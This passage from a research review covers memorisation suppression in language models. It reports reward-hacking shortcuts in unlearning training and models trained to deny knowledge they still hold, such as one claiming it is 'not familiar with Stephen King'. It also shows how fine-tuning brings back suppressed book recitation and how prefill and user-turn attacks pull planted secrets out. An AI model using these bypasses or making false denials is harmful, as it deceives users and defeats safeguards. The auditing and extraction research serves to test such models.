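To let the model still quote when wanted, Chen and colleagues trained another version with a hidden instruction before each pair, chosen at random from "Copying: No" and "Copying: Yes". The paraphrase remained the preferred text under "No", but under "Yes" the model was rewarded for preferring the memorised original.

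They mixed these pairs equally with general preference data and trained the finished Tulu 3 model on them. The results, again in per cent, were:

| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Web text copied | 11-grams copied in creative writing | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Original, asked in a prompt to be fully original | 16.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| ParaPO without the instruction | 15.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
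| Trained switch, "Copying: No" | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Trained switch, "Copying: Yes" | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

Ordinary chat training had already cut book copying from about 16% in Tulu 3's base model to 1.2% in the original Tulu 3. The switch made its biggest difference on web text and quotations.

The last two rows describe the same weights. Changing one line of instruction raised quotation recall from 10.5% to 27.5%, so the model had clearly retained many of the quotations it didn't reproduce under the other instruction. This is good evidence of suppression, obtained without further fine-tuning. The results also show that an instruction works much better once the model has been trained to follow it, since a plain English request not to copy from the web had little effect on the untrained model.

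The model still copied some text with "Copying: No", and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well it follows instructions, fell from 32.8 to 23.9. With "Copying: Yes", the score was 34.8. An earlier version, trained without the general preference data, copied only 0.1% of the web passages when told not to, but it scored just 5.2 on AlpacaEval.

Chen and colleagues used only two fixed phrases and left more varied instructions to later work. A company that hosts a model can choose the phrase and hide it from users, but anyone using an open-weight model can type "Copying: Yes". *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) instead adjusts activations while the model is writing, without changing the weights.

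### Rewarding difference

An older method rewarded difference from the memorised text without supplying a paraphrase. Kassem (2023), in *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, gave small GPT-Neo models 50 tokens from a known training passage and had them write the next 50. The training used PPO, and Kassem compared three rewards:

R₁ = 100 − BLEU(y, s)

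R₂ = 0.5 · [100 − BLEU(y, s)] − 0.5 · PPL(y)

R₃ = −BERTScore(y, s)

Here y is the model's continuation and s is the real one. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two share, on a scale from 0 to 100. PPL is perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns the text high probability. BERTScore compares the two texts using a second model's representations of their words, so it partly reflects meaning.

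An example with invented text and perplexities shows why R₁ is not enough. Suppose a memorised sentence begins "Every morning the baker" and continues "opened the shop before the sun came up". For simplicity, the table replaces BLEU with the percentage of words in the new continuation that also occur in the original.

| Continuation | Difference from the original | Perplexity | Reward for difference alone | Reward with the perplexity term |
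|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied: "opened the shop before the sun came up" | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Paraphrased: "opened her store while it was still dark" | 87.5 | 10 | 87.5 | 38.75 |
| Nonsense: "seven blue cabinet of if loudly Tuesday spoon" | 100 | 500 | 100 | −200 |

If the reward measures only difference, nonsense scores higher than the paraphrase, because the paraphrase reuses the word "opened". Adding the perplexity term ranks the paraphrase above the nonsense, but other useless continuations can still outscore it. A repeated word soon becomes predictable to a language model, so "dark" written eight times might have a perplexity of 4. Its combined reward would be 50 − 2 = 48, which is more than the paraphrase gets. A fluent sentence about football could also outscore the paraphrase. A reward for usefulness has to depend on the continuation's meaning as well as its fluency.

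Kassem's models learned shortcuts of this kind. Early in training, they produced the memorised text in all capitals or all lower case. They then changed single words or numbers, and later whole phrases. With too much training, they produced question marks or repeated words. A KL penalty like the one in Llama 2's training was meant to prevent some of this.

The perplexity term didn't reliably help either. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model it improved fluency but allowed more copying. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, perplexity was worse with the term (8.60) than without it (6.10). Kassem got the best balance from BERTScore. With that reward, the largest model produced 321 continuations that scored at least 75 on BLEU, the usual threshold for near-copying, down from 1,036. Average perplexity rose from 1.92 to 4.46.

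Kassem's idea of a paraphrase differs from ParaPO's in a way that matters for privacy. In his example, the model should replace a person's street address with a different one, which protects the person but gives a false address. A faithful ParaPO paraphrase would keep the real address.

Kassem also tested the models with 100 extra tokens of context, which makes memorised text easier to extract. The training raised the largest model's average difference score in this test from 10.6 to 44.6 out of 100, so it still helped, but the model copied more than with the shorter prompt. He did not test further fine-tuning or look for the text in the models' activations.

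### Refusing near a boundary

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, returned to refusals, but rewarded the model for refusing only questions about a chosen subject. For each forbidden question, they had GPT-4o-mini write a similar one about somebody else, so a question about Stephen King might become one about J.K. Rowling. They called these questions the boundary set because they lie just outside what the model should refuse.

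The reward for answer y to question x has two parts:

Forget set: r(x, y) = 0.5 · [y matches a refusal pattern] + 0.5 · [y names the subject]

Boundary set: r(x, y) = 0.5 · [y matches no refusal pattern] + 0.5 · [ROUGE-L(y, y₀) > τ]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The reference answer is y₀, and τ is the similarity threshold for the model's answer to count as good.

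The formula for the forget set doesn't measure whether the answer leaks anything. "I'm not certain, but Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*" would earn the full reward, since it names King and contains a phrase that matches the pattern. The patterns also mostly describe ignorance. In one example, the trained model replied that it was "not familiar with Stephen King". That reply is false if the model still holds the information, but an automated judge gave it full marks for truthfulness.

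Before reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on written refusals. They needed this step because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. One of their algorithms, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

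Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If one answer in four gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the rewarded answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others have about −0.58. If every answer gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, Llama 3 8B's average score on the forbidden subjects fell from 76.9 to 27.7 with GRPO, and its score on neighbouring subjects fell from 87.6 to 73.7. When the researchers replaced the boundary set with questions about other forbidden subjects, the score on the forbidden subjects fell to 19.9, but the score on neighbouring subjects fell to 23.6 because the model refused almost everything. Without the initial fine-tuning on refusals, the score on the forbidden subjects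 was still 71.4.

Adversarial prompts extracted more from the trained model than plain questions did. With GRPO, it scored 38.3 on adversarial prompts and 16.8 on plain questions, although the original model had scored about the same on both.

Zhang and colleagues also tested relearning by fine-tuning the suppressed model on the original forbidden passages, and they report that it strongly resisted. But the passages were continuous text, while the training had taught the model to refuse questions. Given what Yoon, Hong and colleagues found about the form of new data, fine-tuning on answered questions might have produced a different result.

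### Forbidden words and judges

Researchers simplified the reward in 2026, then found problems with simple rewards. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) introduced PURGE, in which GPT-4 extracts names and phrases from a model's own answers about a subject. The researchers check the terms and keep the 50 most descriptive. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains none of these 50 terms and 0 otherwise. This needs no reward model, and anyone can verify the score by searching the text.

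Such a reward gives no credit for partial progress, since an answer with one forbidden term earns the same zero as an answer with ten. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) instead tried exp(−n/τ), where n is the number of times forbidden terms appear and τ sets how quickly the reward falls. They also tried a version that gave more weight to terms closely connected with the subject. Models trained with these graded rewards reached similar levels of forgetting up to three times faster, but didn't clearly forget more in the end. After 1,500 steps, the score on plain questions about the subject was 0.382 with the exponential reward and 0.365 with the original one, compared with 0.539 before training.

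A list of words can't detect an answer that reveals the fact in other words. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, compared four rewards on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, using ten famous people as the subjects to forget. They first fine-tuned each model to answer with useful information on a nearby topic. After reinforcement learning, a separate language model judged the answers to questions not used in training. The table gives the median percentage across the ten subjects for two sizes of model.

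| Reward | Useful on the broader topic (1.5B / 7B) | Leaked the information (1.5B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| F, which is 1 if no forbidden term appears and 0 otherwise | 2 / 96 | 1 / 50 |
| 0.4F + 0.6NF, where N is the probability that the answer is not a refusal | 98 / 98 | 31 / 37 |
| A judge's score, highest for useful answers on a broader topic with no leak | 99 / 98 | 3 / 2 |
| The probability that the answer is a refusal | 0 / 9 | 0 / 7 |

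With the word-list reward, the smaller model learned to refuse, while the larger one learned to leak the information in different words. The judge's reward produced the best combination by a wide margin, but it depended heavily on the preparatory fine-tuning. Without that step, no 7-billion-parameter model learned anything useful from this reward, because its sampled answers gave GRPO too little to compare. The judge also gave no reward for refusals, so a user who asks about Tony Blair may get a helpful paragraph about something else and never learn that the model is withholding an answer.

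These differences did not show up in the RWKU benchmark scores. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the judge found leaks in 32.5% of answers from the model trained with the word-list reward and in none from the model trained with the refusal reward. But the word-list model scored better on the benchmark, where its forget score fell by 0.316, compared with 0.261 for the refusal model.

Balbastre and colleagues say their results do not rule out relearning or extraction. They also tested only the single most likely answer to each question, so a user who asked the same question several times might see leaks the researchers missed.

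## Copyrighted books in commercial models after further fine-tuning

The ParaPO study left open whether copying returns after further fine-tuning. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) examined this question in three commercial chat models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's V3.1, and looked for much longer passages. All three models normally refuse to recite long stretches of a copyrighted book. After fine-tuning to expand plot summaries into prose, they reproduced long passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

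The researchers chose 81 books by 47 contemporary authors and cut each into excerpts of a few hundred words. GPT-4o summarised every excerpt, and the fine-tuning data paired the summaries with the original text. To test a book, the researchers gave the fine-tuned model summaries of the book's excerpts and collected 100 replies to each summary. A company building a writing assistant might fine-tune a model in much the same way without intending to defeat a safeguard.

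For 30 of the books, the fine-tuning data consisted of other books by the same author. For the remaining 51, it consisted only of novels by Haruki Murakami, and the test books were by 32 other authors. The second case is unrelated fine-tuning, since Murakami's novels do not contain the text of the test books, such as *Twilight*.

The test books were not in the fine-tuning data, but nearly all of them were probably in the models' pretraining data. Of the 81 books, 80 appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, two pirated collections that feature in lawsuits against AI companies.

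### Measuring how much of a book comes back

The study's main measure is called book memorization coverage, or bmc@5. It is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five:

bmc@5 = (words of the book inside at least one matching run) / (all words of the book)

To calculate it, the researchers compare every reply with the whole book and mark each run of five or more consecutive words that match. They then unmark any stretch of five or more words that also occurs in the prompt, because the model could have copied it from there. A run left with fewer than five words no longer counts. Finally, they combine the marks from all the replies.

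Suppose an entire book consists of these 20 words: "The old lighthouse keeper counted every ship that passed before dawn and wrote their names in a small green notebook." The summary in the prompt is "A lighthouse keeper counts ships and lists them in a small green notebook", and the model gives three replies.

| Reply | Matching run | Words that count |
|---|---|---|
| "The keeper counted every ship that passed before midnight" | 4 to 10 | 4 to 10 |
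| "He logged every ship that passed before dawn and slept" | 6 to 12 | 6 to 12 |
| "At night he sat and wrote their names in a small green notebook" | 12 to 20 | None |

The third reply has the longest match, but its last five words are in the summary. Without them, only "and wrote their names" is left, which is one word too short to count. The other two replies cover words 4 to 12 between them, so the score is 9/20, or 45%, although the longest run that counts in any one reply is seven words.

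That difference becomes large in real books. When Liu and colleagues combined all of GPT-4o's replies about *The Hunger Games*, they found an unbroken block of 3,761 covered words, but the longest run in a single reply was 467 words, the longest of any single reply in the study.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.36%, and no matching run was longer than 26 words. It complied with the requests, following the summaries but telling the story in its own rather florid prose. The researchers ran this full baseline only for GPT-4o because of the cost, but say that preliminary tests of the other two models gave similar results.

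GPT-4o's score of 7.36% before fine-tuning is probably not evidence of even a little memorisation, because a fine-tuned model can score higher than that by chance. In the study's appendix, pairs of unrelated books had an average score of 0.90%, while books compared with fine-tuned models' replies about unrelated books averaged 11.10%. The second figure is presumably higher because 100 replies to every excerpt add up to about a hundred times as much text as one book, which gives common phrases many more chances to match. Even a score of 15% would therefore be weak evidence that a model had memorised a book.

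The scores after fine-tuning were far above that. Among the 51 books tested on Murakami-trained models, average coverage was about 51% for GPT-4o, 48% for Gemini and 47% for DeepSeek. The variation between books was much larger than the variation between models, as these examples show (all in per cent):

| Book | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Gemini after | DeepSeek after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
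| *Coraline* | 7.9 | 91.9 | 75.9 | 63.3 |
| *Twilight* | 9.9 | 85.9 | 57.3 | 65.5 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8 | 79.2 | 67.0 | 57.2 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 50.6 |
| *Sapiens* | 8.5 | 68.1 | 85.1 | 74.4 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3 | 25.4 | 29.0 | 26.1 |
| *Midnight's Children* | 6.0 | 22.6 | 26.1 | 27.2 |
| *Portnoy's Complaint* | 4.0 | 20.1 | 26.3 | 22.5 |

The three models could largely reproduce the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90 between their scores. Books with more ratings on Goodreads also tended to score higher. Both patterns would make sense if the companies had trained their models on similar data in which popular books appear many times.

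The 30 books in the same-author arrangement had a lower average, 35.24%. Their scores ranged from about 20% for Ian McEwan's *On Chesil Beach* to 61% for Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go*. The two arrangements tested different books, so the lower average isn't evidence that an author's other books make worse training data than Murakami's.

### What the controls imply

To check whether the result was specific to Murakami's novels, the researchers fine-tuned models on five other authors, chosen at random, and tested each model on a book by someone else. Coverage was almost the same as after training on Murakami, with a correlation of 0.98. The amount of text reproduced depended on the book being tested and hardly at all on which author's work was used for fine-tuning.

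Two more controls used Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as the test book. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels restored about as much of the book as fine-tuning on Murakami did. But fine-tuning on machine-written stories with the same kind of task raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs.

The Woolf result shows that a developer could bring back copyrighted text without using any in fine-tuning. It is also strong evidence against the claim that fine-tuning taught the models what they recited. GPT-4o produced 425 consecutive words from *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on Murakami alone. A model would not produce that much of a novel by chance, so its weights must have held the text already.

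The results with machine-written stories show that learning to expand summaries does not by itself make a model recite memorised books. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, when the models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels but not the synthetic stories. Only training on Woolf's text could therefore restore their access to what they had memorised. A plausible mechanism is that when a model has already memorised the correct answer to a training example, reciting it is the easiest way to reduce the loss, so the model learns to recite in general. Unfamiliar stories would not teach this because the model has no memorised copy to recite.

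However, Woolf's novels also differ from the synthetic stories in style and vocabulary, so a model trained on the stories may simply have learned to write prose that is less like Atwood's. Human-written novels published after the models' pretraining ended would make a better comparison. Repeating both controls on more than one book would also help.

Summaries closer to the original text did not draw out noticeably longer runs of it. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, all the correlations were between −0.09 and 0.09. This is evidence against the concern that the prompts gave the answers away, as Feng and colleagues found long adversarial strings did, even though the summaries were detailed, kept the characters' names and followed the order of the original sentences.

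The models also reproduced passages that the summary in the prompt did not describe. Such passages made up 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. In the *Midnight's Children* test, 23 different summaries led to the same excerpt. These passages were usually similar in meaning to the one described in the prompt, so a user who wants a new scene in an author's style might get an existing one without realising it.

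### One model at three stages

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can test the base models of GPT-4o and Gemini, so the low scores before fine-tuning could have several explanations. Meta has released both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so Liu and colleagues could test the same books before chat training, after it, and after further fine-tuning on Murakami.

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | bmc@5 |
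|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| Chat model | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| Chat model after fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The study's clearest evidence that chat training suppressed the books without removing them comes from comparing the model at different stages of training. The base model could reproduce much of the text, in unbroken blocks of up to 2,680 words. Chat training reduced the share it reproduced to close to chance, and fine-tuning on another author's novels restored most of it. Two French novels followed the same pattern, even though all the fine-tuning data was in English.

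It is less clear how much of this suppression Meta intended. Ordinary chat training can have the same effect, as it did in Tulu 3. It teaches a model to answer in its own words, which may be enough to stop most recitation. Training that explicitly rewards a model for not copying might hold up better, but Liu and colleagues did not test any model they knew had been trained this way.

### How much of a book the scores represent

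A score of 50% does not mean that someone could read half the book. Most of the covered words were in short runs:

| Length of the longest run covering a word | Same-author training | Murakami training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10 to 19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

The study's headline figure, that models reproduced up to 85 to 90% of a book, is correct under its definition but easy to misread. After training on Murakami, average coverage was 48.54%, but runs of at least 50 words made up only around 3% of a typical book. Chance matches are most common in runs of five to nine words.

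In the worst cases, runs of 50 words or more in GPT-4o's replies still covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Such runs in Gemini's replies covered 41.6% of *Sapiens*. Short phrases therefore don't explain the high scores for these books.

The scores also depend on the number of replies. Each book had about 300 excerpts on average, so each score draws on roughly 30,000 replies, and a word counts as covered if even one reply reproduced it in a long enough run. This is a sensible way to find out what a model's weights hold, but it exaggerates what one user would see. The summaries also came from the books themselves, and anyone who can summarise every page of a novel in order already has a copy. However, models also recited passages from elsewhere in the book, which shows that a summary need not exactly match the passage it draws out.

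Cooper and colleagues give a similar warning about their own scores in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Most of their measurements used many separate prompts, and they say that even a high score does not guarantee that someone could reconstruct the book.

Gemini often returned an empty reply with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation, including for *Twilight*, *Sapiens* and *The Hunger Games*, so some of its scores understate what the weights hold. Fine-tuning had weakened the suppression inside the model, but Google's output filter was still running outside it. Liu and colleagues doubt that better filters will solve the underlying problem. They are right about open-weight models, but customers can reach Gemini only through Google's servers, and there the filter clearly blocked some copying that the training no longer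 prevented.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the models learned from complete pirated books rather than from passages quoted on websites. They searched two public web collections, with more than 8 trillion tokens in total, for the longest runs of text from each book. About 61% of the runs were missing, but this fell to 26% when they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation. Even 26% is too high, because it includes a passage from *Divergent* that was on a web page in the collection with some formatting in the middle. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

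Newer models have replaced all three of these commercial models, so the study cannot show whether companies have since changed their pretraining data, suppressed books more thoroughly or started checking what fine-tuned models produce.

### Few weights, mostly in the early layers

Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, had already seen a smaller Llama model reproduce suppressed books again, and they examined where its weights had changed. Their work followed that of Nasr and colleagues, who had shown that fine-tuning and other unusual treatment could make ChatGPT output short pieces of its training text.

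Ma and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. They gave the model 500 tokens of a book and compared the next 30 it generated with the original. The score was the number of distinct tokens found in both passages divided by the number found in either, so a perfect score was 1. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the base model's median score was 1, while the chat model scored close to zero on all nine books in the main test. After they fine-tuned the chat model on excerpts from other Gutenberg books, its score for *Alice* rose to about 0.9.

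The model did not reproduce four of the nine books any better after fine-tuning. Two were obscure, and the other two were added to Project Gutenberg only after Llama's training data ended. Liu and colleagues' study lacks this comparison, which shows that the same fine-tuning did not make the model appear to remember books it had probably never seen. Fine-tuning the base model also made little difference, presumably because it had no suppression to undo.

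The researchers then compared each weight before and after fine-tuning. About 14% of the weights had changed by more than 1%, and only about 0.15% by more than 100%. The large changes were mostly in the earliest of the model's 80 layers. Within those layers, they were about seven times as common in the attention parts, which carry information between positions in the text, as in the other main component. Ma and colleagues conclude that chat training mainly changes how a model interacts with users and leaves most of its memorised text intact.

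There are reasons to be careful with the small percentage. In a model with 70 billion weights, 0.15% is about 100 million. A weight that starts near zero can double without much affecting the output, so the largest relative changes are not always the most important. The researchers did not test whether those changes alone, without the billions of smaller ones, would bring the books back. The results suggest that suppression of books is as fragile as the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues studied, though these results concern layers of the network rather than positions in the text.

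### Why courts care whether safeguards hold

AI companies have told regulators that their models contain no books. OpenAI wrote to the US Copyright Office in 2023 that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". If that is wrong, companies could face legal trouble over both how they trained the model and the model itself.

The legality of training on copyrighted books without permission depends on fair use, a rule in US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors, including harm to the market for the original work. In 2025, federal courts in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on books was fair use. According to Liu and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, a key reason for both rulings was the lack of evidence that the models reproduced the books.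 Anthropic later settled its case after the court declined to excuse the company's use of pirated copies.

Liu and colleagues argue that evidence of recitation could change the outcome of future cases. They compare chat models with Google Books, which stores complete scans but shows users only short extracts. A US appeals court accepted that arrangement in 2015, partly because Google protected the scans well, and warned that poorly secured copies could count against fair use. If users can easily get long passages out of a model, the same reasoning might apply to the model's safeguards. The US Copyright Office took a similar position in 2025 on the third fair use factor, how much of a work the defendant copied.

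The weak point in this argument is the phrase "with little effort". Liu and colleagues had to fine-tune the models, summarise the books in detail and collect thousands of replies. A judge could see that as proof that the safeguards are inadequate, or as a lot of work to reproduce a novel that the person already owns. The case would look stronger if a commercial writing tool reproduced books for customers who had not asked for them.

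Whether the model itself is a copy is a separate question. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that if a model contains a copy of a book, then making the model counts as copying, and so does downloading its weights, even if nobody ever asks it for the text. A company might still have a fair use defence. If the model only holds information from which it can assemble the text on request, the output may infringe copyright but the model probably does not.

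US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper point out that a compressed music file meets this definition because it produces the same song every time, while a language model may give a passage in one reply and something different in the next. They think courts applying current law will most likely take a practical approach and treat a model as a copy of a particular work only if that work is easy to extract, though they find this result unsatisfying. Lemley used to represent Anthropic, Meta and Stability AI in copyright cases, and Cooper has helped run several of the main extraction studies.

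Their test would have to be applied to each book separately, because a model can reproduce one book from its training data and not another. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on both *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, for whom the case against Meta is named. Given a short piece of the opening of the *Harry Potter* book, the version of the model without chat training generated nearly all 304 pages, with a 99.2% match. The same procedure produced nothing close to the original text of *Sandman Slim*.

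Under this test, a base model that recites a novel on request would contain a copy of it, but the chat version might not, even though its weights still hold the same text, because the text is harder to extract. Suppression could therefore protect a company in court without removing anything from the model. How much it protected the company would depend on whether judges consider fine-tuning a straightforward way to extract a book, a question that Liu and colleagues' results make hard to avoid.

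In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), Haviv and colleagues argue that reconstructing training data from a model does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy. They compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the recognisable image appears only after a separate system has interpreted the signals. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, since the model generates the text itself, and that careful studies rule out the prompt as the source. Their technical point seems right, at least for runs of several hundred words, but it does not settle what the law should call a copy.

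Courts have only begun to consider whether a model contains copies of its training data, and two rulings from November 2025 differ. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that it could reproduce, a decision now under appeal. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London found that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. Liu and colleagues think the London court might have decided differently if it had seen evidence that the weights retained copies. They also think such evidence could make a company liable in every country where it distributes a model, wherever the model was trained.

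No US court had ruled on whether a model is a copy when Lemley and Cooper completed their article in the summer of 2026, although more than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI were pending. A company that loses may face worse than a fine. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) points out that if judges decide a model contains a copy of a book, the plaintiffs could ask for the infringing copies to be destroyed.

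## Models trained to keep a planted secret

In the studies of copyrighted books, researchers had to infer what the models had memorised, because outsiders cannot check the training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a secret themselves and then training the model not to disclose it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, did this with three kinds of open-weight chat model and compared ways of recovering the secrets. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault or secret a model organism, and they use it to test their methods.

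### Three kinds of secret

All three kinds of model learned their secrets through supervised fine-tuning. The training data combined examples that taught the secret and adversarial examples, in which a user tries to get it and the model declines.

The hidden-word model plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but must never say it. Its training data contained 300 conversations in which a user guesses from the model's hints, plus 150 adversarial examples. The word appears nowhere in the data, so the model had to learn it from the hints alone. An early version appeared in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025).

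The encoded-instruction model receives an ordinary question followed by an instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to follow the instruction, such as answering in the style of a telegram, without revealing it. It was trained on about 43,000 examples of following such instructions and 5,000 of keeping them secret.

The gender model answers every question as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man), but denies having any information about the user's gender. One training question was about how much iron the user needs each day, and the answer was 18 mg in the female version's data and 8 mg in the male version's. The training data had 500 examples of this kind and 150 refusals to state the user's gender. The researchers added another 75 examples because the model kept confusing questions about the user's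 gender with questions about its own.

For the hidden-word and gender models, they also mixed in about ten times as much unrelated chat.

The three secrets differ in how much they can show about information stored in a model's weights. The encoded instruction is always in the prompt, and the original chat model could already decode some Base64, so recovering the instruction shows only that the model will reveal what it has just decoded. The user's gender is stored in the weights, but a random guess would be right half the time. The hidden word is the most similar to a stored fact that a developer might want to suppress.

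### Checking that the models had learned

An auditor might find no secret because the model never learned it. Cywiński and colleagues therefore gave each model a task that required the secret. They asked the hidden-word model to pick any word and give a hint about it, and a judge rated how clearly the hint pointed to the planted word. The encoded-instruction model had to follow 20 instructions that were not in its training data. The gender model answered 400 two-choice questions whose correct answers depended on the user's gender.

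The original chat models scored at or near chance. The fine-tuned models did about as well as the original models did when the prompt included the secret, which is good evidence that the fine-tuned models had learned it.

### The audit

Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had introduced the auditing game, in which four teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Cywiński and colleagues replaced the human teams with a small language model. This auditor received one question and one reply, then guessed the secret. It guessed both with and without the results of an additional technique, so the change in its score measured how much the technique helped.

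The auditor was always smaller than the model under investigation, because the people checking the most capable models may have only weaker models to help them. But the kind of secret was known in advance, which gave the auditor a considerable advantage. It got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the encoded instruction. GPT-4 rated how close in meaning the best of the five guesses was to the real instruction. The auditor for this task could not decode Base64, so it couldn't read the instruction in the prompt.

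The researchers used two sets of questions. In the ordinary questions, they asked for a hint or for everyday advice, and the models sometimes revealed the secret in their replies. In the direct questions, they demanded the secret, and the models usually refused.

### Reading a secret from activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which changes the activations. After the last layer, it multiplies them by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final step to activations from a middle layer:

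p = softmax( W · norm(h) )

Here h is the middle-layer activations at one position, norm rescales them, W is the matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens suggest what the model represents at that stage, even if later layers keep it out of the reply. For one hint from the "gold" model, the list of these tokens began with "gold" and included the word in several other languages and many forms of "sorry". A simpler method compares the activations directly with the vector that represents each token.

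A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to recognisable subjects, such as precious metals. Others are active on almost any text, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked each feature f by

score(f) = (average activation of f at the chosen positions) × log(1/d)

where d is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active. To take an invented example, a feature for punctuation might have an average activation of 8 and be active on half of all tokens, which gives a score of 8 × log 2, or about 5.5. A feature for gold might average only 3 but be active on one token in 10,000. Its score is 3 × log 10,000, or about 27.6, so it ranks much higher. The auditor received either short descriptions of the top features or the tokens most similar to them.

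The researchers chose where to read the activations based partly on each secret. For the gender model, they read them at words such as "my" in the user's question. An auditor who didn't know what to expect would have to search much more widely.

### What worked

Unusual questioning recovered two of the three secrets almost every time, while reading activations helped less. These are the auditor's scores on the direct questions, in per cent:

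| Information given to the auditor | Hidden word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, similar tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Reply after adding noise to the activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
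| Reply after many examples of broken secrets | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Reply with its opening words supplied | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Model writes the user's next message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The scores for the encoded instruction measure similarity in meaning, so a score of 95.9 doesn't mean that 95.9% of the guesses were correct. For gender, random guessing would score 50%.

Supplying the opening words of a reply had also defeated the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues studied. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation probably works for a related reason, since the adversarial examples taught it to keep the secret only in the assistant's replies.

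In preliminary tests of ten supplied openings on the gender model, success ranged from 44.6% to 88.0% depending on the wording. A tester who tried only one of the worse openings might have concluded that the model kept its secret well. All ten openings scored at least 98% on the encoded instruction.

Reading activations was more useful when the model was answering an ordinary question. The logit lens raised the auditor's success at guessing the hidden word from 42.1% to 84.0%. When the researchers took the same information from the original chat model, success fell to 19.4%, so the improvement must have come from the fine-tuning. But no method of reading activations was best for every secret, and on ordinary questions the logit lens made the auditor slightly worse at guessing the encoded instruction.

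These results come from single exchanges. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might uncover the secrets through longer conversations, without special techniques. Researchers have since tried similar methods on secrets that nobody planted for a test, in Chinese models that censor political subjects.

### Why the hidden word was harder to recover

The hidden-word model resisted even the two techniques that worked almost perfectly on the other models. Supplying the opening of its reply usually stopped it from refusing, but it often gave a wrong word, such as "secret", instead of the hidden one.

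Cywiński and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes gave the word in another language. Asking for a translation did not work alone, but combining it with a supplied opening greatly increased success. They suggest that the training strongly suppressed one English token but left the tokens for the same word in other languages available.

The supervised loss may explain this. The training hints contain many places where "gold" would be a natural next word but the text continues with something else. Training on these examples makes "gold" less probable but does not directly lower the probability of its French or Polish equivalent. The other two models lacked a single forbidden token that training could suppress as consistently. If this is right, training protected the hidden word better against one form of disclosure but did not make the model forget it.

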